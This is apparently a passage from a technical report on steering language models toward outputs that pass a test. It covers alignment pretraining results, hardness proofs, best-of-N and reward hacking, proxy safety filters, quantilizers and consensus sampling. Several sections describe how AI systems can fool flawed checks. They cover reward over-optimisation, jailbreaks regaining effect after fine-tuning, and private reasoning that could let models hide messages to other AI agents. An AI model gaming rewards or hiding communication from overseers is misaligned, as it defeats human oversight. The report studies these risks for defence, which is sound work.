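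*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each base model dilemmas with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one.

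| Training text | Dilemmas covered by synthetic documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column is the better test, because the researchers wrote no synthetic documents for those questions. An improvement of this size matters most for long tasks. If an agent faced twenty such choices and its answers were independent, rejection sampling would need about 156,000 attempts on average to get all twenty right at a failure rate of 45% per choice, and 6.6 at a rate of 9%.

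The difference remained after both models received the same fine-tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%. Training on the good examples lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by at most four percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit.

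Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, insert short first-person reflections into ordinary documents. Another model reads part of a web page and writes a reflection on it, guided by a written constitution of values. A special assistant marker precedes each reflection and later introduces the assistant's replies. The marker works much like a control token, except that it labels a speaker instead of a test result. About 10% of documents received a reflection, which increased the number of training tokens by 0.55%.

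The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. At that scale, on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, the model trained on reflections throughout chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than one trained on the same reflections only at the end. With smaller models and less data, the gap was only about 4 points. Adding reflections only at the end was enough to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

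The two papers therefore disagree about whether late training is enough to change a model's choices. This may be because Tice and colleagues' documents show AI systems making choices much like those in the test, while the reflections comment on ordinary web pages, and what a model learns from them has to generalise further. But the models, data and tests all differ, so the comparison can't settle the question.

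The benefits of the reflections also depend on later training. Minder and colleagues found that the improvement on dilemmas appeared only if the fine-tuning examples expressed the same persona as the reflections. When they trained the finished models further on chemistry texts, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, although mixing in a small amount of the original safety data prevented this. Both papers measure which answers a model tends to give, which gives some information about Z. Neither measures the proportions in which the good answers appear, so they don't show how close the models are to a conditional distribution.

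### What no training can reach

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* proves that if P ≠ NP, there is an efficient autoregressive model p and an efficient test G such that no efficient autoregressive model has exactly the distribution p(x | G). For this p and G, no amount of time or money spent on training could produce such a model.

This proof needs only one base model and one test because the formula is part of the text, rather than part of the model as in Pachet and Roy's proof.

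1. The base model writes a logical formula, a separator and a truth assignment. Every such text has positive probability, whether or not the assignment makes the formula true.
2. The test passes texts in which the assignment makes the formula true, which is quick to check.
3. Suppose an efficient model q had the distribution p(x | G). It would give a formula positive probability only if the formula had a satisfying assignment, since otherwise no passing text begins with it.
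4. To find out whether a formula is satisfiable, one could then run q over it and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. A positive product means yes and zero means no. This would solve SAT in polynomial time.

The proof depends on the difference between zero and a tiny positive probability, but a model that gave all failing texts a combined probability of 10^−30 would be good enough in practice. The paper also formally defines a model as ending in a softmax, which makes every token's probability positive. Such a model can't assign zero probability to the texts a test rules out, whether or not P equals NP. The argument about SAT therefore applies only to models that can set some probabilities to zero.

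*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves a result that does not depend on exact zeros. The result holds even if the number of parameters grows polynomially with the length of the text. The parameters may come from unlimited data and computation, or even from an all-knowing adviser.

The result assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve given a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the input's length. A trained network's weights are such a hint. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but if it were false, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

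Lin and colleagues' target is a conditioned model in all but name. The base model writes 0, 1 or an end marker with probability 1/3 each, and a text passes if it encodes a formula followed by a satisfying assignment. Suppose we want to know whether φ, a formula with m variables, is satisfiable. We build a new formula φ′ with k extra variables that is true in only two situations:

- all its variables are 0;
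- its first variable is 1, the next m satisfy φ, and the last k − 1 have any values.

If φ has #SAT(φ) satisfying assignments, φ′ has 1 + 2^(k−1) · #SAT(φ). All of them are equally likely after φ′, and only one begins with 0. So the conditioned model's next token is 0 with probability

1 / (1 + 2^(k−1) · #SAT(φ)).

With k = 3, this probability is 1 if φ is unsatisfiable and at most 1/5 otherwise. For the earlier three-variable formula, which has four satisfying assignments, it is 1/17. A network whose probabilities were always within a factor of 2 of the correct ones would give at least 0.5 if φ is unsatisfiable and at most 0.4 if it is satisfiable, so a single next-token probability would decide SAT. If the network is less accurate, a larger k separates the two cases. Lin and colleagues show that the result still holds when the target gives every text positive probability.

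This proof requires the network to be accurate after every formula. A network that failed only on rare, difficult formulas could still be close to p(x | G) overall. Ruling that out requires a condition that is hard on typical texts, such as the condition that a document states a number and then its prime factors. Such documents also come from conditioning a simple model. The base model writes random digits, and the test checks that the last two numbers are primes whose product is the first. Cao and Vempala observe that, if factoring is hard, every ordinary autoregressive model is at a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the distribution of these documents once the numbers are long enough.

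### Training first, then rejecting failures

Training can still produce a useful approximation, and rejection sampling can discard the outputs that fail the test. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* proposes GUARD, which trains a model q to approximate p(x | G) and then samples from q until an output passes. Every output it returns passes, but the outputs come from q(x | G) instead of p(x | G).

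An identity from the start of the report, now with q as the model being conditioned, shows what the training has to achieve:

KL(p(· | G) ‖ q) = KL(p(· | G) ‖ q(· | G)) + log(1/Z_q).

Here Z_q is the probability that an output of q passes. The first term on the right is the distortion that remains after failing outputs are discarded. The second is the logarithm of the average number of draws needed to get a passing output. Neither term can be negative, so reducing the left-hand side lowers the upper bound on both.

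In one experiment, Gemma-2B had to write 30-token texts containing the word "amazing", which it does by chance about once in 435 attempts. Training used 800,000 draws.

| Method | Average draws per text | KL from target to output |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling from the base model | 435 | 0 |
| Forcing "amazing" at the end if it is missing | 1 | 6.06 |
| GUARD | 2.4 | 0.63 |

The forced texts do badly because texts in which "amazing" appears naturally before the end keep the same probability as under the base model, although conditioning should make them 435 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 435 is 6.07, almost exactly the measured divergence.

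The paper describes GUARD as "almost preserving the ideal distribution", which seems generous. A divergence of 0.63 means that a text from the target is typically about half as likely under GUARD as under the target. Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that the total variation distance is at most 0.56. A sampler can correct the remaining error by comparing each output's probability under p and q, but the version tested in the paper converged very slowly.

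GUARD did similarly well on a harder task, in which a small model had to give a sad story a very happy ending. The share of outputs that passed rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

Whether training reduces total computation depends on how many texts the developer needs. In the first experiment, GUARD saves about 432 draws per text, so it makes up for the 800,000 training draws after about 1,850 texts, not counting the computation used to update the network.

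### Finding the first good outputs

Any such training needs examples of successful outputs. The simplest approach is to sample from the base model, keep the outputs that pass, and fine-tune on them. In the "amazing" experiment, 800,000 samples would yield only about 1,840 examples.

GUARD's main training method, distributional policy gradient, draws from the current version of q instead. It weights each passing output by p(x | G)/q(x) to correct for q already producing some outputs more often than others. As q improves, more draws pass and training speeds up. Once 41.6% of outputs pass, the same number of draws yields about 180 times as many examples as at the start.

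The early stage is still slow, so the best version starts by prompting the base model to use the word "amazing". Prompting alone raises the pass rate with little compute, but it distorts the proportions. The prompted model tended to put the word near the beginning and wrote texts that resembled one another. Fine-tuning on the prompted outputs that passed, followed by distributional policy gradient, removed most of this distortion.

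These conditions were only moderately rare. If one output in a billion passed, 800,000 draws would almost certainly contain no success, and neither method would have anything to learn from. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward would have the same problem, because every draw would receive zero reward. The developer would then need another source of examples or feedback, such as a better prompt, human demonstrations or partial credit for near misses. If passing requires inverting a one-way function, no efficient method can produce examples for typical prompts, because that method would also invert the function.

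### Does reasoning before the answer help?

Many current models write out their reasoning before their visible reply. This gets around part of the limit on autoregressive models, as does the private draft in which a model picks two primes before writing their product.

Lin and colleagues describe a model that first writes a random truth assignment, then a formula that the assignment satisfies, and finally hides the assignment. The visible text is always a satisfiable formula, and every satisfiable formula of a standard kind can appear. If NP is not contained in P/poly, no efficient autoregressive model without hidden text can produce exactly this set of outputs. The hidden text has to come first because text written after the answer can't affect it. The construction produces the right set of outputs, but it doesn't show that hidden text can give them the right probabilities.

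This works only if the model chooses the problem, as with the primes. When a user supplies the formula, the worst-case hardness results still apply, because generating a polynomial number of reasoning tokens, each computed in polynomial time, is still a polynomial-time algorithm.

Reasoning can still help with moderately hard conditions. A transformer does a limited amount of computation per token, and *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites results showing that enough intermediate steps increase what it can compute. But the model must repeat this computation for every reply, so training hasn't done it in advance. A model that drafts several answers in its reasoning and keeps one that meets the condition is in effect doing best-of-N inside a single output.

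Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to measure how well training has worked. The probability of a visible reply is a sum over every passage of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are usually too many to add up. GUARD uses this probability, q(x), both in its training weights and in its estimate of the remaining distortion. A developer would have to estimate the sum or condition the reasoning and the reply together, which is a different target.

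Letting a model reason privately may also make it less safe. Arnon and colleagues point out that a model can't generate pseudorandom text without private memory, which also limits its ability to hide messages to other AI agents in ordinary-looking replies. Reasoning that other readers can't see provides this memory, so while it helps a model plan a good reply, it could also help the model communicate in secret.

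## What happens when the test for good behaviour is wrong or too costly?

VGB and sequential Monte Carlo can recover from errors in V because they apply the true test G to finished outputs. If the test is wrong, no later step corrects it. Developers seldom have G for a property like harmlessness, so they use a proxy G′, such as a trained classifier, a set of unit tests or a rater with limited time. Even a perfect sampler then draws from p(x | G′) rather than p(x | G).

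### How many passing outputs are truly good?

Let Z still be the probability that an output of the base model is truly good. Let t be the probability that a good output passes the proxy, and f the probability that a bad one does. By Bayes' rule,

P(good | passes) = t·Z / (t·Z + f·(1 − Z)).

Suppose one output in a million is good, and the proxy passes every good output and one in 10,000 bad ones. A million draws then contain, on average, one good output and about 100 bad outputs that pass, so only about 1% of passing outputs are good. An exact sampler for p(x | G′) therefore produces good outputs only about 1% of the time, and its total variation distance from p(x | G) is about 0.99.

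The table shows the share of passing outputs that are good when t = 1.

| Good outputs of the base model | f = 1 in 100 | f = 1 in 10,000 | f = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

For 99% of passing outputs to be good, false passes have to be roughly a hundred times rarer than good outputs. Showing that a test is this reliable can be impractical. To establish with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 million bad outputs pass, a developer would have to run the test on about 300 million bad outputs and see every one fail.

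*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and relates it to the number of draws needed. Rejection sampling with the proxy takes C = 1/(t·Z + f·(1 − Z)) draws on average, so the share of accepted outputs that are good is C·t·Z. In the one-in-a-million example, the sampler stops after about 9,900 draws on average, compared with a million for a correct test, only because the proxy passes bad outputs.

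If the proxy gives a score, a developer can raise the score required to accept an output, but this helps only while f falls faster than t. Dorner and colleagues prove that if t/f levels off at R as the threshold rises, the share of good outputs approaches R·Z/(R·Z + 1 − Z), and that best-of-N has the same limit as N grows. With R = 10,000 and Z = one in a million, that limit is about 1%. They also prove that accuracy with few samples doesn't determine accuracy with many. On school mathematics problems, 4-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter verifiers gave equal accuracy with few samples but different accuracy with more.

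Drawing more outputs therefore can't make up for false passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued this for code checked by unit tests in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They found that when a wrong answer does harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

A second test would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. Two tests that each pass one bad output in 10,000 would together pass one in 100 million, which raises the share of good outputs in the example from 1% to 99%. Real tests, however, tend to make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed eight language models that judged answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate for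 correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the rate for wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the majority vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 samples per question it raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

### Why more samples can make the result worse

False passes do more damage when the sampler looks for the highest score. Suppose a base model writes three kinds of output:

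- ordinary ones, with a true reward of 0.5 and a probability of 98.99%;
- good ones, with a true reward of 0.9 and a probability of 1%;
- overrated ones, with a true reward of 0 and a probability of 0.01%.

The reward model is right about the ordinary and good outputs but gives the overrated ones a 1. Best-of-N then behaves as follows.

| N | Returns a good output | Returns an overrated output | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
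|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 94% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |

The estimated reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. They prove that if all estimated rewards differ, the average true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. A developer who knows the true reward of some samples can therefore look for the turning point and stop increasing N there.

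Dorner and colleagues prove that when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N can over-optimise, getting worse as N grows, only if a higher score sometimes indicates a lower chance of being right. In the example, an answer that scores 1 is less likely to be right than one that scores 0.9. If higher scores always indicate a better chance of being right, noise in the reward model limits what best-of-N can gain but doesn't make it deteriorate.

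### Coverage and reward error

Huang and colleagues ask how well any method can do, compared with a target distribution p*, when the reward model is imperfect. The method can sample outputs from the base model p and has access to each one's probability and estimated reward, but not its true reward. Two quantities determine the answer. The first, ε², is the average squared error of the estimated reward over the base model's outputs. The second, the coverage coefficient C, is the average of p*(x)/p(x) over outputs of p*. C can be much smaller than C_seq, which is the largest value of the same ratio.

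They prove that for every method there is a case in which its average true reward falls short of the target's by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

For hard conditioning, C equals C_seq, which is 1/Z. In the one-in-a-million example, C is a million and ε² is 1 in 10,000, so √(C · ε²) is 10. Rewards in that example range only from 0 to 1, so a bound of 10 guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require ε² to be 1 in 100 million, the same error rate needed in the Bayes calculation.

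For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall, up to constants, by

R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/N + √(N · ε²),

where R_max is the highest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows because a good output is more likely to be among the draws. The second rises because best-of-N can make any output up to N times as likely as it was under the base model, so the average squared error of the outputs it returns can be up to N times larger too. The best N balances the two terms and leaves a shortfall of order ε^(2/3) in the worst case. This is worse than the order ε that the lower bound allows. With ε = 0.001 the two are 0.01 and 0.001, leaving aside the other factors. If C_seq is small as well, a well-chosen N achieves order ε, apart from a logarithmic factor.

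### Raising probabilities more cautiously

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the exponential in the tilted distribution with a straight line. It aims to sample from

p(x) · max(0, (r̂(x) − λ)/β),

where r̂ is the estimated reward, β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm draws N outputs to estimate λ, then uses rejection sampling. No output's probability rises by a factor much above R_max/β, so a very high estimated reward can't dominate the result, and the number of draws needed is also of order R_max/β. Exponential tilting can require exp(R_max/β).

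In the three-output example with β = 0.004, this distribution returns a good output 98.8% of the time and an overrated one 1.2% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.89. Exponential tilting achieves at most about 0.83 at any β. The overrated outputs are hard to remove because they make up 1% of outputs with an estimated reward of at least 0.9, and they can't be identified from the estimates alone.

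With the right β, the shortfall is at most a constant times √(C · ε²), which matches the lower bound. Drawing more samples at that β never invalidates the guarantee. But choosing β requires knowing C and ε, or tuning it on examples with known true rewards.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and chemistry questions. The table shows their results for the small language model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics, with up to 8,192 draws per question and the best β for each reward model.

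| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N: change in accuracy | InferenceTimePessimism: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Caution prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the strongest two. Many differences across Huang and colleagues' experiments were not statistically significant. They think this is because the answers were either right or wrong, in which case C = C_seq and best-of-N should already do well.

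One of them, Adam Block, later co-wrote a partial defence of best-of-N, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). The paper measures success by win rate, which is how often a method's output is better by the true standard than one from the base model. It assumes that the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical outputs correctly, and proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is then optimal. Too large an N still leads to over-optimisation, which a modified version avoids. By win rate, InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse than this modified version. Which method is best therefore depends on whether the size of the true reward matters or only how it ranks outputs.

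### Calibrating against known answers

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use a small calibration set of 200 problems with known answers to decide how much weight to give each of several models. Their sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP) raises each model's probability for an output to its own power and multiplies the results, using exp(reward) in place of a probability for reward models. They choose the powers that give the highest true reward on the calibration set.

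A power can be negative, which makes a model's preference for an answer count against that answer. One experiment combined a simulated reward model of adjustable accuracy with an image-reading model that got 63.4% of multiple-choice science questions right on its own. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, calibration gave it a negative power, and the pool did better than the answering model alone. Following the reward model would have done far worse.

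In another experiment, one of four small language models wrote up to 200 answers to each school mathematics problem, and all four scored them.

| Model that wrote the answers | One sample | Strongest version of best-of-N | SLOP, highest-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

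Some of the gain comes from letting a stronger model choose. When Gemma wrote the answers, the power for Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four models, was over three times that of any other. Adding models helps less if they make the same mistakes. In a simplified case with bell-curve scores, Wang and colleagues derive a formula which implies that if every pair of models has a correlation of 0.5, no number of them is more useful than two independent ones.

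SLOP was not tested on safety. Calibration requires correct answers, which are easy to get for school mathematics but hard to get for harmlessness. If harmful outputs that fool the models are very rare, a calibration set of 200 problems will probably include none.

### A safety filter followed by a reward model

Deployed systems often filter outputs for safety and then use a reward model to pick the most helpful of those that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how the errors of the two steps combine. The filter lets through a few unsafe outputs, and the reward model may then score exactly those highest.

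In a toy example, 39% of outputs are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the rest. The reward model's errors are five times larger on the unsafe outputs, so with enough draws the highest-scoring output is usually unsafe. When the highest-scoring output that passed was selected, the share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the outputs that passed kept the share near 2.3%.

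They also sampled 256 replies from a 7-billion-parameter model to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful content. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, filtered the replies, and a separate classifier judged which were truly safe. When a reward model called Beaver selected the replies, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8% on the same replies with the same filter. A filter's accuracy therefore doesn't by itself determine how safe the whole system is.

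Limiting how far selection moves from p(x | G′) limits the damage. Let κ be the unsafe share of p(x | G′), which is 1 minus the share of good outputs in the Bayes formula, and let C now measure coverage relative to p(x | G′). Wachi and colleagues prove that the final unsafe share is at most

κ + √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ)),

however many outputs one draws. With κ = 1% and C = 2, this is about 11%. The bound can't bring the share below κ, and a cautious method can do worse than plain best-of-N when the reward model happens to favour safe outputs. With Skywork, the cautious method selected unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, against 6.8% for best-of-N.

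Selecting more cautiously also helped only modestly in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced best-of-75, which picks the highest-scoring of 75 candidates, with a softer random choice among them. No single setting was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations for every type of error in the scores.

### Tests that no fast program can run

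Sometimes a correct test would take too much computation or can't be computed at all. "This program never deletes the user's files" is a clear property, but no algorithm can decide it for every program, for the same reason that none can decide whether any given program eventually stops. The conditional distribution still exists mathematically, but rejection sampling can't draw from it because that requires checking whether each output passes.

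Restricting the question can make it decidable but still impractical to answer. If a program reads 128 bits and always stops within a second, running it on every input would show how it behaves, but there are 2^128 inputs, too many to test. Testing 1,000 random inputs is a proxy, but it misses a flaw that affects one input in 10,000 90% of the time, and it almost always misses a flaw that only a secret password triggers.

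One remedy is to accept only programs that come with a machine-checkable proof of the property. This makes f zero, so every passing output is good. But t may be very small, since many safe programs have no short proof, and rejection sampling then takes 1/(t·Z) draws. It also preserves the model's relative probabilities only among programs with proofs.

If a correct test exists but is slow, a fast proxy can reduce how often one has to run it. In the one-in-a-million example, running the slow test only on outputs that pass the proxy takes about 101 slow tests per good output, instead of a million. Outputs that pass both tests are exact samples from p(x | G), because this proxy never rejects a good output. A proxy that rejected some good outputs would make some kinds of good output too rare.

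Conditions about later consequences are even harder to test, because the text alone doesn't determine whether they hold. The target can weight each text by the probability w(x) that things go well after it. One could sample from this target without knowing w(x) by drawing a text, simulating what happens next once, and keeping the text if the simulation ends well, which an accurate simulator would make happen with probability w(x). The simulator is the proxy, and f is the probability that it shows a good outcome when the real one would be bad. Nobody knows how large f is for consequences that take years or depend on many people's reactions. Trying the outputs in the real world would measure f, but only by causing the harm that the test was meant to prevent.

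### Does a test only have to work on what the model writes?

Under cryptographic assumptions, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2026) proves that efficient filters for a model's outputs do not always exist. A developer may reply that a filter only has to handle the texts that one particular model produces, not every model or every possible text. The Bayes formula supports this reply, because t and f are averages over the base model's outputs. A text that fools the test but has a probability of 10^−30 adds almost nothing to f.

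The reply works best when conditioning changes the model little. If a sampler multiplies each output's probability by at most C_seq, a mistake with probability q under the base model has probability at most C_seq · q under the sampler. For the A/B toy model, where C_seq is 3.8, a false-pass rate of 1 in 10,000 stays below 4 in 10,000. If C_seq is a million, the bound for the same rate exceeds 1 and gives no protection.

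The test also has to be reliable on each prompt, not just on average. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B solved 27% of 128 mathematics problems on average but almost never solved 44 of them. Good outputs on those 44 are so rare that even with a test that has few false passes, most of the answers that passed would be wrong. Someone looking for a harmful reply will also search for prompts on which the test fails, and an error rate measured on ordinary prompts doesn't cover those.

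A new model can invalidate the measurement too. Iyengar compared 17 models on a standard set of programming problems and found that wrong programs from stronger models were more likely to pass the same unit tests. The false-pass rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. On MATH-500, 16 of 19 reward models also passed more wrong answers from a larger model than from a smaller one. Adjusting the threshold for each model removed the difference, but unit tests have no threshold to adjust. Developers therefore have to remeasure f whenever the model changes, including after training it to pass the test.

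## Are there weaker goals that are tractable and still protect?

Conditioning requires every output to pass the test and the passing outputs to keep their relative probabilities from the base model. A fast sampler that met both requirements for every model and test would solve NP-hard problems, but a developer can relax either requirement.

### Declining to answer

If the test runs fast and the system is allowed to decline, the first demand is easy to meet. The system draws up to N outputs, returns the first that passes, and declines if none does. It never returns a failing output, whatever the model or the test. It declines with probability (1 − Z)^N.

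| Z | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 (the toy model) | 5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The hardness theorems still apply, but the system now refuses in hard cases instead of searching endlessly. On Pachet and Roy's model with 300 variables and a single satisfying assignment, it would almost always decline, while best-of-N would return an output that fails the constraints.

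When the system answers, its answer is an exact sample from p(x | G) for that prompt. But it mostly answers prompts the base model already did well on. If Z is 0.26 for half the prompts and one in a million for the rest, the system declines 52% of the time at N = 10 and still declines 50% of the time at N = 1,000.

Declining also has to be safe. A chatbot can refuse a question without doing much harm, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them unusable.

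### Limiting the harms that the test misses

Let B be any bad event, such as code with a flaw that the test doesn't detect. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(B | G) = p(B and G) / Z ≤ p(B) / Z.

If the base model produces B with probability 10^−9 and passes the test with probability 10^−3, the conditioned model produces B with probability at most 10^−6. The bound holds for every B, including harms nobody has thought of, and it doesn't require a program that recognises B.

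Rejection sampling takes 1/Z draws on average, so the same factor limits both the computation and the added risk. If a developer stops after N draws, the probability of any event rises by at most a factor of N, because the chance that any draw lands in B is at most N · p(B). With N = 100 in the example, the risk per prompt is at most 10^−7, though the system would decline about 90% of the time.

This link doesn't hold for faster samplers. The bound on VGB's running time doesn't depend on Z, so with a good enough value estimate it could condition on an event with a probability of 10^−12. The bound on risk would then allow a 10^12-fold increase. A developer using rejection sampling would run out of computing power long before that.

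The base model's proportions also matter for safety. In the earlier example, where an 11-bit string passes if it begins with 1 or is all zeros, suppose the all-zeros string is harmful in a way the test misses. Conditioning only roughly doubles its probability, but a token-by-token sampler with a perfect yes-or-no verifier raises it 1,024-fold.

This suggests a weaker goal than exact conditioning, which is to require that every output pass the test and be at most C times as probable as under the base model. Within that limit, the ratios among passing outputs can change. Closeness in total variation is not a substitute, since a sampler within 0.01 of its target might still produce B 1% of the time. Closeness in Wasserstein distance is not one either, because a sampler can be close to its target and still often produce outputs of a kind that the base model almost never produces.

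A developer can impose the cap on any sampler q, including a trained network, if the probabilities q(x) and p(x) are available. The system draws x from q, returns it with probability

min(1, C · p(x) / q(x)),

and otherwise declines. It then returns x with probability at most C · p(x). Suppose training has raised the probability of a dangerous output from 10^−9 to 10^−3. With C = 100, the system returns that output with probability 10^−7. If training has moved the model far from its base, however, the system will decline most of the time.

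The hard part is knowing p(B). Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 10^−9 takes about three billion outputs with no instance of B, and someone has to recognise B if it occurs. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, lists estimating the probability of rare dangerous behaviour as an open problem. The bound also applies to each prompt separately. At a risk of 10^−6 per prompt, a million independent prompts have a 63% chance of producing B at least once.

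### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed a kind of agent around this bound, called a q-quantilizer. It ranks possible actions by estimated utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples one of those actions in proportion to its base probability. This is the same as conditioning the base distribution on the action being among the best q, so Z = q.

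Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the key property as Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where D(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of action a before and after. Now let c(a) be a harm that the utility estimate ignores, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q.

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that from the base distribution, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. A quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

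In the earlier example with a faulty reward model, 1% of the base model's outputs were good and 0.01% were overrated. A 0.01-quantilizer returns a good output 99% of the time and an overrated one 1% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.89, slightly better than that of best-of-400. But a 0.0001-quantilizer returns an overrated output every time.

The main objection to quantilizers is that the base distribution must already be very safe. If one in 1,000 of its samples is catastrophic, the bound on the probability of catastrophe for a 0.001-quantilizer is 1, which guarantees nothing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer built by conditioning a language model on being a good and capable person becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. Selecting for the best biology plans, for example, might select text by a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The method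 also gains little for the computation it uses, since a thousand draws give only about 10 bits of selection. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimise without a generative model, not safer than the generative model itself. That seems right, and it means a quantilizer can't make an unsafe base model safe.

A model trained on trustworthy people's behaviour may still be unsafe to build on. Suppose those people would take a harmful action with probability 10^−15, but a model trained on limited data gives it 10^−6. A 0.001-quantilizer built on the model could then take that action once in a thousand times. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person would give it. The leftover probability goes to asking for help. Staying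 close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the real person. But if the plausible models disagree about everything, the system can only ask for help.

The theorem also assumes that the hidden part of the reward has an upper limit. Without that limit, huge hidden gains could offset equally huge hidden losses in the base distribution, and a quantilizer might select only the losses. Carey proves that if hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee.

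In Carey's experiments on three simulated control tasks, quantilizers scored higher on the true measure than agents trained to maximise a flawed one. They clearly beat plain imitation on only one task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two was video pinball, the only task that met the theorem's assumption. The pinball data contained only 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was about four games.

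MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that makes nine decisions in a row, each as a 0.1-quantilizer, can raise the probability of a particular sequence of actions by a factor of up to 10^9. If it instead chooses the whole plan at once as a 0.1-quantilizer, it raises that probability by a factor of at most 10.

### Requiring several models to agree

A quantilizer needs one base model that is known to be safe. The method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses several models and requires only that enough of them are safe, even if no one knows which. It is meant to prevent harms that no inspection of an output can detect, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a carefully planted flaw in code.

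Their algorithm takes k models, the number s of those models assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. Each round has three steps.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives y.
3. Return y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

After R rounds without success, the system declines.

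Suppose s = 2 and three models give an answer probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. The algorithm accepts the answer with probability 0.009/0.010, or 90%. If the third model gives the answer a probability of 0.6 instead, the acceptance probability falls to about 4%, so the algorithm seldom accepts an answer that only one model strongly favours.

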